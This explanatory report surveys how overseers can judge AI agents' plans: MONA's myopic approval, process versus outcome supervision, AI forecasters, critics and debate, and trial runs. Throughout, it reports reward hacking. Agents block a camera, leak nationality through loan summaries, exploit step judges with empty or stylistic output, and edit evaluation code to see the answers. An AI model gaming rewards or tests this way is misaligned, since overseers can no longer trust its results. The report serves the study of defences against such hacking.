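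If approval can be wrong by up to ε, the agent might choose an action that the overseer overrates by ε over a better one that the overseer underrates by ε. Each choice can then cost up to 2ε, and over *T* steps the agent can fall below the expert by as much as

$$2\varepsilon T$$

For a six-step migration with errors of up to 0.05, this comes to 0.6, which is a lot if a successful migration is worth 1. This is the worst case, and random errors would usually do less harm, but small errors still matter more in long tasks.

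In the camera game, when approval was less accurate, the agent had to count rewards from more future steps to play well, which increased the risk of hacking. Even with large random errors in the approval, though, the agent played well without hacking with some settings. With no approval at all, it needed to look further ahead to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very inaccurate approval, probably because large random errors sometimes favour the moves that block the camera.

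One of MONA's researchers argued that an agent trained this way can be inefficient without being useless, in response to a common worry that it would only learn to look productive. For example, a distracted overseer of an agent booking a restaurant table might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". But the overseer can see the history, and will probably approve going back and clicking the right link. The researcher also recommended showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that opens, to prevent simple mistakes. This reply is convincing for tasks where mistakes are easy to see and undo, but less so for a migration whose faults appear a month later.

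Developers also have to choose how large a step should be. MONA can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. In the coding task, for example, the agent could have used the second step alone to write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

A compromise is to count actual rewards for the next few steps and rely on approval beyond that. In the camera game, counting rewards over more steps generally improved play but led to more hacking. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, hacking began only when rewards were counted over more steps. A developer with a real task won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously how many steps of rewards to count.

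MONA does not guarantee that an agent won't hack its rewards. An agent may stumble on the first part of a hack because that part looks good for other reasons, and then learn to exploit it. It may also plan ahead for reasons unrelated to MONA's rewards. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that an agent trained myopically could still learn to pursue goals within a task, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might carry out hacks that training never rewarded.

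MONA also discourages strategies that are good but hard to understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. In Go, rejecting such moves would only weaken play, because the rules define winning exactly. Rejecting them makes more sense where the reward is unreliable and a surprising strategy could be either brilliant or harmful. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of the time, since developers could still detect and correct most hacks. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

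### When approval depends on results

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by testing what each summary led to. They gave the summary to a separate copy of the model that was not being trained, let it decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as approval. This brought hacking back, even though MONA still ignored the agent's own later rewards. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to decide by nationality.

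This supports the objection that results can come back in through approval. The researchers list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict whether it would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits the overseer can't foresee |
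| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finish the task in a simulator or for real, and use the result | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator, and use the result | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
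| Let the agent finish the task for real, and use the result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making and carrying out one.

The paper also lists prediction markets among the possible sources of approval, but the researchers later clarified that an overseer must not approve a step just because a highly accurate predictor forecasts a result that looks good. Approval has to rest on consequences that a trusted person can imagine and understand. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would see only the high forecast and approve the hack.

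The mathematics also implies that if approval perfectly predicted the highest observed reward still available after each move in the camera game, MONA's agent would learn to block the camera, as the ordinary agent did. A better forecast makes MONA more useful only if it predicts what people want, because a more accurate forecast of a flawed reward makes hacking more likely.

The loan agent and the shopping chatbot used different hacks, which is why the results of the two experiments seem to conflict. In the shopping experiment, ratings given after simulated consequences produced much more useful advice than immediate ratings, because the chatbot's hack was a false claim that the simulation exposed. The loan agent's hack worked through the simulated decision itself, so simulating the decision rewarded the hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend judging steps in advance and using other methods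 against single-step deception. Judging in hindsight still looks better where the main danger is a false claim that the results will expose.

Heath tested how the choice of approval affects safety in the camera game. Besides exact approval, Heath built versions with random errors, systematic errors, and scores from a trained model. Each score was the model's estimated probability that a move belonged to intended play, minus its estimated probability that the move belonged to a hack.

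The best agent trained on these learned scores never hacked, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games and did neither in the rest. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly play has little chance to hack. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might produce good play or bring the hacking back.

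The trained model also learned from examples of both intended play and hacks, so someone had to know what the hack looked like. But MONA's main attraction is that it can work even if nobody knows that. Heath left approval based on simulated results for future work, so the experiments don't show how quickly hacking returns as approval depends more on what the agent achieves.

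## Feedback on steps compared with feedback on final answers

Most of the evidence comparing feedback on steps with feedback on final answers comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a person can grade each step.

### Valid steps and promising steps

Two vans each carry two crates, and each crate holds 15 lamps. To work out how many lamps there are, a model writes:

1. There are 2 vans with 2 crates, so there are 2 + 2 = 4 crates.
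2. Each crate holds 15 lamps, so there are 4 × 15 = 60 lamps.

Suppose a problem involves two vans carrying two crates each, and a model's first step adds the numbers when it should multiply them. The final answer is still right because both methods happen to give four, but with three vans, adding would give five crates instead of six. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, so it rewards the whole solution, including the mistake. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step, so it marks the addition as wrong.

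A step label can record whether the step is valid or how likely the work is to succeed from there, and the two often differ. Adding 2 and 2 is invalid here, but a model that continues from "4 crates" will probably still reach 60. A student may also correctly rearrange an equation into a form they can't solve. An overseer approving a plan needs a prediction of how likely it is to succeed, but validity concerns only the step as written. For example, deleting the old column is a sensible last step in the blog's migration, but it breaks the billing script.

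### Two experiments that seemed to disagree

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate complete human-written solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a trained judge model chose among them.

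The researchers trained one judge to predict whether the final answer would be right, and another on people's labels for 9,856 steps. The labellers, who could see a correct solution, marked the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Their labels therefore combined a step's validity with its chance of leading to the right answer.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
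|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Judge trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

When answers were chosen the same way, the two kinds of training differed by less than two percentage points on final answers. But the model trained only on final answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to correct answers. In a problem about face masks, it got the right total after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for wrong steps are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

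The judge trained on final answers reduced reasoning mistakes almost as much as the judge trained on step labels. Its scores matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final results, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step was easier for the judge than working out the answer itself.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found that process supervision also gave better final answers. The study used MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, and models built on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative, and usually stopped at the first mistake. A positive step had to be correct and make progress. A judge model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was right, and a solution's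 score was the product of these probabilities.

When this judge picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. It beat both a majority vote and a judge trained on final answers. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues did not measure how many of the chosen solutions contained wrong steps, and they used the judges only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

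The amount of feedback explains much of the disagreement. Lightman and colleagues had about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier study. Their smaller experiments suggest that a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which fits the earlier result. Step labels also have more of an advantage on harder problems. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that the answer is wrong adds little, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is.

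Right answers reached by wrong reasoning may also have misled the judge trained on final answers. In a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for each method, Lightman and colleagues had their best judge decide whether each whole solution was right, which caught many of these cases. Training on these decisions worked noticeably better than training on final-answer checks, but training on step labels worked better still.

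### Scoring a step by continuing from it

Labelling steps by hand is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided it by defining a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. A model finishes the solution *N* times from the same step. If *M* of these continuations reach the right answer, the step's score is

$$\frac{M}{N}$$

Suppose a model continues eight times from "2 + 2 = 4 crates". Seven continuations reach 60 and one contains an error and reaches 64, so the step scores 7/8, or 0.875. All eight continuations from the valid first step, "each van carries 2 × 15 = 30 lamps", reach 60, so that step scores 1. A person would approve the valid step and reject the other, but the scores are close because the mistake in the rejected step hardly affects the final answer.

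To test whether a person's labels predict success, the person can label the steps first, and the model can then continue from both approved and rejected steps. If 75% of continuations succeed from approved steps and 25% from rejected steps, the labels predict success well. If the figures are 75% and 70%, the labels barely predict success, even if the person judged the validity of every step correctly. Continuing from rejected steps takes only computing time, so the test also avoids the problem of selective labels.

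Eight continuations give only a rough score. If the true chance of success is 50%, the score will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29% of the time. Developers often count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model recovers from an invalid step 20% of the time, the chance that the step is counted as correct is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, with four continuations and $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, with eight.

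The score also depends on which model completes the solution from that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that wrong steps get inflated scores when the model corrects itself later. This makes the score a worse measure of whether a step is valid, but not a worse predictor of success, because a model that corrects its mistakes is more likely to succeed.

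### How well validity predicts success

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with continuation labels, which count a step as correct if any continuation from it reaches the right answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 86% of steps with four continuations per step, and on fewer with more continuations. But if most of the steps were correct, labelling every step correct would also have agreed with most of the hand labels.

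The link is weaker for harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 AI solutions. The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a solution picked at random had a 50% chance of having a right answer.

| Problems | Right answers that contained a wrong step | Chance of a right answer, given a wrong step |
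|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 34% |

When the experts found no wrong step, the answer was almost always right, and the researchers removed the exceptions, which made up less than 1% of cases. A favourable label therefore predicted success very well, but an unfavourable one became less informative as the problems got harder. The experts could also see correct solutions, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the AI solutions because too few experts agreed about them. An overseer judging an untested plan can't see a correct solution or discard the difficult cases.

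Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained judges on different kinds of step label and gave them two tests. In one, scored out of 100, the judge had to find the first wrong step. In the other, it had to choose one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Score for finding the first wrong step | Right final answers when choosing |
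|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another AI model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Of the three judges, the one trained on people's labels was the best at finding mistakes but the worst at choosing right answers. The differences in choosing were small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. A judge that is good at finding mistakes marks down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which lowers its score when only the final answer is graded. The AI model's labels and the continuation labels agreed on where the mistake was in only about 40% of solutions.

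One remedy is to keep both kinds of label. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step one label for correctness and another for its chance of success, estimated from eight continuations.

The two kinds of score also combine differently. If each of three steps independently has a 90% chance of being valid, there is a 73% chance that all three are valid. But if an overseer forecasts the whole plan's chance of success after reading each step, and says 90% each time, the final forecast is still 90%, because each forecast already accounts for the remaining steps.

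### Why developers went back to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on mathematics, coding and logic without feedback on its steps. The company rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model's accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided learned judges of either steps or results for these tasks because models learned to exploit them in long training runs and retraining the judges took substantial resources. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company also dropped step judges because, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek did use learned judges for tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps,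 because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues showed how a model can exploit step judges. They trained a small model on AIME problems, using only a step judge's scores as the reward, and repeated the experiment with a different judge.

One judge estimated the chance of success from each step. The average score it gave rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the model's accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems, rewording the model's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, which means that much of the gain came from style.

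The other judge looked for mistakes, and each solution got the score of its worst step. The model learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contained no mistakes, so it earned a perfect score, but accuracy fell to zero. An overseer who only looks for mistakes in a plan could similarly approve "migrate the database carefully and fix any problems", which specifies too little to contain any.

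The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so it had little chance of earning a high score by solving them. A stronger model might also have become better at mathematics. But AI developers also want to train models on tasks that the models can't yet do, and the same problem could arise there.

### Where step feedback has returned

Step judges now mostly supplement checks on results. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as a way to give partial credit when results provide too little feedback. They also help in tasks where nobody can simply check a final answer. For example, *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a judge that scores each line of an AI-written medical note. The judge gave only 0.03 to a neurologist referral that the AI had made up.

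*BioPRM* (2026) is closer to plan approval because its judge checks the instructions for biology experiments. The judge gives a verdict on each step and a separate verdict on the whole protocol. It checks consistency, so it can catch a step that contradicts an earlier one, but a consistent protocol can still fail in the laboratory.

It is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore estimate an action's value from how the task turns out. These estimates predict success, but training on them again rewards agents for results, including those achieved by tricks. The paper instead uses software to check each step against stated requirements. These checks are harder to fool than a learned judge, but they cover only what someone specified.

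### The case for supervising process

Ought (2022), a research organisation, argued that developers should supervise how AI systems do their work instead of rewarding their results. Some of the most important tasks, such as setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, produce results too late to learn from. Even when results arrive in time, a capable system may learn to manipulate the measurements, for example by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

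One of Ought's examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. This is a good argument that people can sometimes judge a plan before seeing its result. But engineers can test many parts of a telescope before launch, and they understand those parts because of earlier successes and failures.

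Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction could gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Having users rate each action separately removes this incentive, provided later ratings don't count towards earlier actions, as in MONA.

One objection to supervising steps is that it takes more human effort. A final answer in GSM8K is a few characters long, while a worked solution takes several sentences. A commenter on Ought's post argued that people might make better use of their limited effort by specifying the desired result more precisely. That makes sense where a good measure of the result exists, but more precision doesn't help much when the result is decades away.

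Another objection is that supervising steps may limit performance. Ought expected strong pressure to train whole systems on results, since this almost always improves whatever single measure developers choose. DeepSeek similarly said it didn't show its model human solutions before reinforcement learning because human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones. Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision, the safer method, also performed better. But they compared judges that chose among finished solutions, so their result doesn't show that process supervision would train a better model.

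### How far the evidence applies to plans

A mathematical solution with no mistakes has the right answer, but a plan with no mistakes can still fail because of something it doesn't mention, such as a script that reads the old column. Approval of every step is therefore much weaker evidence that a plan will succeed than that a proof is correct.

Bad steps are also more likely to be rewarded outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues caution that wrong reasoning in mathematics usually makes a right answer less likely, whereas manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. Rewarding outcomes may therefore teach sound reasoning in mathematics but manipulation in other tasks. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback otherwise.

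The continuation test is also harder to run on plans. A model can restart a mathematics problem from the same line as often as needed, but an agent that has deleted a live database column can't go back and try other continuations. The agent can restart on a copy of the database, but how well the scores predict success then depends on how closely the copy matches the real system.

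## Improving the judgement with AI forecasters, critics and trial runs

Before approving a plan, an overseer can learn more about it by running a trial on a copy of the real system, or by asking an AI model to forecast the outcome or look for faults. Forecasts and criticism take only minutes, but they usually rest on a reading of the plan, as the overseer's own judgement does.

### AI forecasts of experiments

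In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took eight tasks from old data-science competitions, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They gave three AI models a middling program for each task. The models proposed 288 changes, made them and measured the new scores. Five models then forecast each new score from the task, the current program, the idea behind the change and the changed lines of code. The researchers dropped 19 of the changes because a run failed or a forecast was unusable.

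The table measures changes in points, where one point is the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task.

| Forecasting model | Variance explained | Right direction | Average forecast per point of actual change | Average actual change per point of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
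| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The 49% of the variance that Opus 5.5 explains corresponds to a correlation of 0.70. By the selection formula, the idea it ranks highest should yield about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea raised the score by two points, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2 on average. It would still be a mistake to scale its forecasts up. The overseer starts from a forecast and wants the likely outcome, so the relevant figure is the one in the last column, which comes from dividing the variance explained by the slope in the column before it:

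$$\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx 0.80$$

A forecast gain of one point should therefore be reduced to 0.8 points. Both slopes can be below 1 because the largest gains include some that the model didn't predict, and the largest forecasts include some that were wrong.

The models would probably do worse in ordinary use, because half of the ideas in this test were plausible proposals meant to lower the score. Someone who knew only which ideas were meant to fail would have got the direction right roughly 74% of the time, not far below Opus 5.5's 82%. The researchers didn't tell the forecasters which ones these were, but a model may recognise a change that a good engineer would avoid. An overseer normally sees only plans meant to succeed, which are harder to tell apart.

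Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance in detecting abusive comments, but only 39% in recognising dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% to 2%. With about 34 ideas per task, a few large changes can move these figures a lot. Still, accuracy on one kind of plan is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

The three strongest models forecast less accurately when they saw the idea without the changed code. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but Opus 5.5 clearly did better with the code and a sample of the data than with the idea alone. More reasoning also raised its explained variance, from 35% at the lowest setting to 49% at the highest. An overseer can therefore have the agent write the code and ask for a forecast before letting the agent run it.

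An accurate forecast isn't always a reason to approve. One task was to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96 points, and the actual gain was 2.75. But a request has a giver only if it succeeded, so this input revealed part of the answer. An overseer who saw only the forecast would have approved a program that is useless for new requests.

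Much smaller models can learn to compare ideas if they have enough past results. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of published methods for language tasks, along with their benchmark scores. They trained small models on 10,619 of the pairs and tested them on the other 869. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better method with the pair in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best small model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025.

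On tasks outside language, such as speech synthesis, the same small model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. It had apparently learned more about which language methods tend to win than about how to judge methods in general. The best of the small models got 67.5% right on a set of pairs from Wen and colleagues, whose much larger system had scored 77% on a similar set.

Mule and colleagues also trained some models to explain their choices. These models were nearly as accurate, at 69% to 73%, but their explanations were often poor. One model came to justify choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. If such a model has a good record, an overseer can use its choices without treating its explanations as evidence.

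### Critics and debaters tested on known answers

Most experiments on AI criticism use questions whose answers the researchers already know. These experiments show whether criticism helps people recognise a right answer, but not whether it makes approved plans turn out better.

How well people judge with a critic's help depends heavily on what the critic shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, but people did better on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the checker's work on these sentences.

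Search results and quoted evidence raised people's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the researchers added the checker's reasoning and verdicts, people did much better on sentences the checker had judged correctly but worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing people two opposing AI arguments didn't help either. The most accurate arrangement, at 91.3%, used the checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people shown the evidence.

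This suggests that a critic should show the overseer the relevant line of the billing script but not its verdict on the plan. The benefit may not last, though. Once people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results in other experiments. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

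*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a little-known scientific or technological topic, and a person chose between the claims before and after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, accuracy didn't improve.

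The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The 95% interval for accuracy after the debate runs from about 47% to 67%, so these people may still have been no better than guessing. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, which suggests that an overseer who is still unsure after hearing both sides should look for other evidence.

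Replacing the human judge with an AI model doesn't reliably help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with assigned personas correctly judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. But when Carro and colleagues used AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%.

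Questions can also prompt overseers to criticise a plan themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking people to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced their over-reliance on the AI without making the work more mentally demanding. People found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, but that question worked less well. This is a reason to test such questions by their effect on people's decisions rather than by how helpful people find them.

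### Better-rated plans without clearly better outcomes

Some of the best evidence on whether criticism improves results comes from medical studies in which health workers wrote plans and an AI model criticised them. This differs from an overseer judging an AI's plan, but the studies show whether criticism that makes plans look better also makes them work better.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses an AI critic that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Doctors who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the critic, and every surveyed clinician who used it thought it had improved care. But the share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the critic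 and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in Penda's clinics. Experts again rated treatment plans better when clinicians had the critic, with 1.71 times the odds of a more favourable rating. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the critic group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the critic group had 0.77 times the odds of failure (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A modest benefit to patients is therefore quite possible, but the improvement in ratings is much better established than any improvement in health.

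One reason may be that clinicians often didn't act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and ignored 23.2%.

Reviewers may also prefer plans because they are better documented. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted care plans and revised them after AI feedback. Academic doctors who read only the written notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. Nobody treated patients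 according to these plans, so the study has no data on their outcomes.

An overseer who reads only the plan is in much the same position as the academic doctors. If an agent revises its plan after criticism, the new version may be more complete and better argued without being more likely to succeed. The overseer will then approve more plans, including more bad ones. Having the critic list its objections separately is safer, because the overseer can then check whether the revision resolves them.

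### Trial runs that guide the planner

After paying people to carry out 43 research proposals, Si and two of the same colleagues helped to build a system that does this work automatically. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. One AI model proposes ideas in ordinary language. A model then writes ten versions of the code for each idea and revises any that don't fit the existing program. The system runs the first version that fits and returns its score.

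The researchers tried this on two problems: improving a small model's mathematics through further training, and training a small language model from scratch as quickly as possible. In each round of search, the planner generated 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the starting program, and others were new.

| | Starting program | Best result from search | Best human result |
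|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The search reached these results within ten rounds. It did better than testing the same number of independent ideas, so the planner was learning from earlier results. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, while the other two models levelled off early.

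Anyone choosing a mathematics idea without a trial would usually have chosen a poor one. For each of the three planners, the average accuracy of the ideas that ran was between about 44% and 48%, so a typical idea did no better than the starting program. The trials helped because they let the system discard the failures and build on the few large successes. The winning score is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers picked the best of hundreds of ideas on the same test questions. They also didn't check whether the best ideas work for larger models or other data.

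Training the planner on trial results was less successful. The researchers used reinforcement learning on the model Qwen3-30B, rewarding each idea with its measured score, or zero if it failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 25% to 34%, but the best score in each round didn't improve. On the other problem, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed to run more often, so the training probably pushed the model towards simple ideas.

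AI agents can also cheat in trials. During development, the AI models several times changed the program in a way that gave it access to the text it had to predict. This lowers the measured error without producing a better model. Si and colleagues prevented this by locking the evaluation code against changes. An overseer should likewise keep an agent from editing the tests that determine whether its trial succeeded.

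### Simulations, pilots and reversible first steps

The simplest trial of the blogging site's migration is to run it on a copy of the database. If the copy is as large as the original, the trial will show how long step 3 locks the table. But it will miss the billing script unless the developer remembers to copy that too.

A pilot uses the real system on a small scale, for instance by showing the migrated version of the site to 1% of readers. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a simulation, but those problems affect some real people. It can also miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as a server that slows down when every reader uses the new version.

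The developer can also put reversible steps first and use them to test the irreversible one. Before deleting the old column, the developer could rename it and wait a month. Any program that still reads the column would then fail, as the billing script would on the first night, and the developer could restore the old name in seconds. Someone still has to watch for errors, because restoring the name won't undo all the effects of a failure, such as unsent bills.

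Rare harm is difficult to detect in any trial. If a plan causes harm in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 runs without harm, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. If the plan does harm once in 1,000 runs, a pilot of 100 has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs. Even the Kenyan trial, with more than 9,000 patients, was too small to determine the critic's effect on death and hospital admission. 14 patients in the group with the critic died or were admitted, compared with 17 in the other group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the critic could have cut the odds of these outcomes by 70% or nearly doubled them.

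More trial runs don't reveal harm that appears only after the trial ends. A two-week pilot that finishes before the end of the month can't reveal a failure in the end-of-month accounts, however many readers take part. When a plan could do rare or delayed harm that nobody can reverse, a successful pilot is a poor reason to approve it. The overseer needs other protection, such as a limit on how much the agent can change at once or a backup kept until after any delayed harm would appear.

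### Cost, delay and shared blind spots

| Aid | Main cost | Usual delay | Errors it catches best | Errors it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | Computing | Minutes | Methods that have done badly before | Missing facts, and tricks that raise the score |
| AI critic or debate | Computing and the overseer's time | Minutes | Specific faults that someone can check | Faults outside the material it reads |
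| Simulation | Building a realistic copy | Minutes to days | Steps that don't run or give wrong results | Differences between the copy and the real system |
| Pilot or reversible first step | Some real harm if the plan is bad | Days to months | Unexpected effects on the real system | Harm that is rare, delayed or appears only at full scale |

The costs of these methods vary widely. The Kenyan critic cost about four cents per patient, while the reinforcement learning experiment on training speed used as many as 1,024 graphics processors at once. So it usually makes sense to use forecasts and criticism to choose which plans to test in a trial.

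A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Overseer B, from the first section, approved 51 good plans and 16 bad ones, a success rate of 76%. Suppose an AI forecaster as accurate as B then judges these 67 plans. If its mistakes are independent of B's, it will approve about 43 of the good plans and 6 of the bad ones, raising the success rate to 87%. If it makes the same mistakes as B, it will approve all 67 and the success rate will stay at 76%.

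The overlap may be especially large when the forecaster and planner run on the same model. The planner can correct the faults it recognises before anyone sees the plan, so those that remain are mostly ones it can't recognise, and another copy of the model will probably miss them too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk in *The Default Trap*, where one model wrote plans, played the users and reviewed the results. They used fixed automatic checks to help examine such errors.

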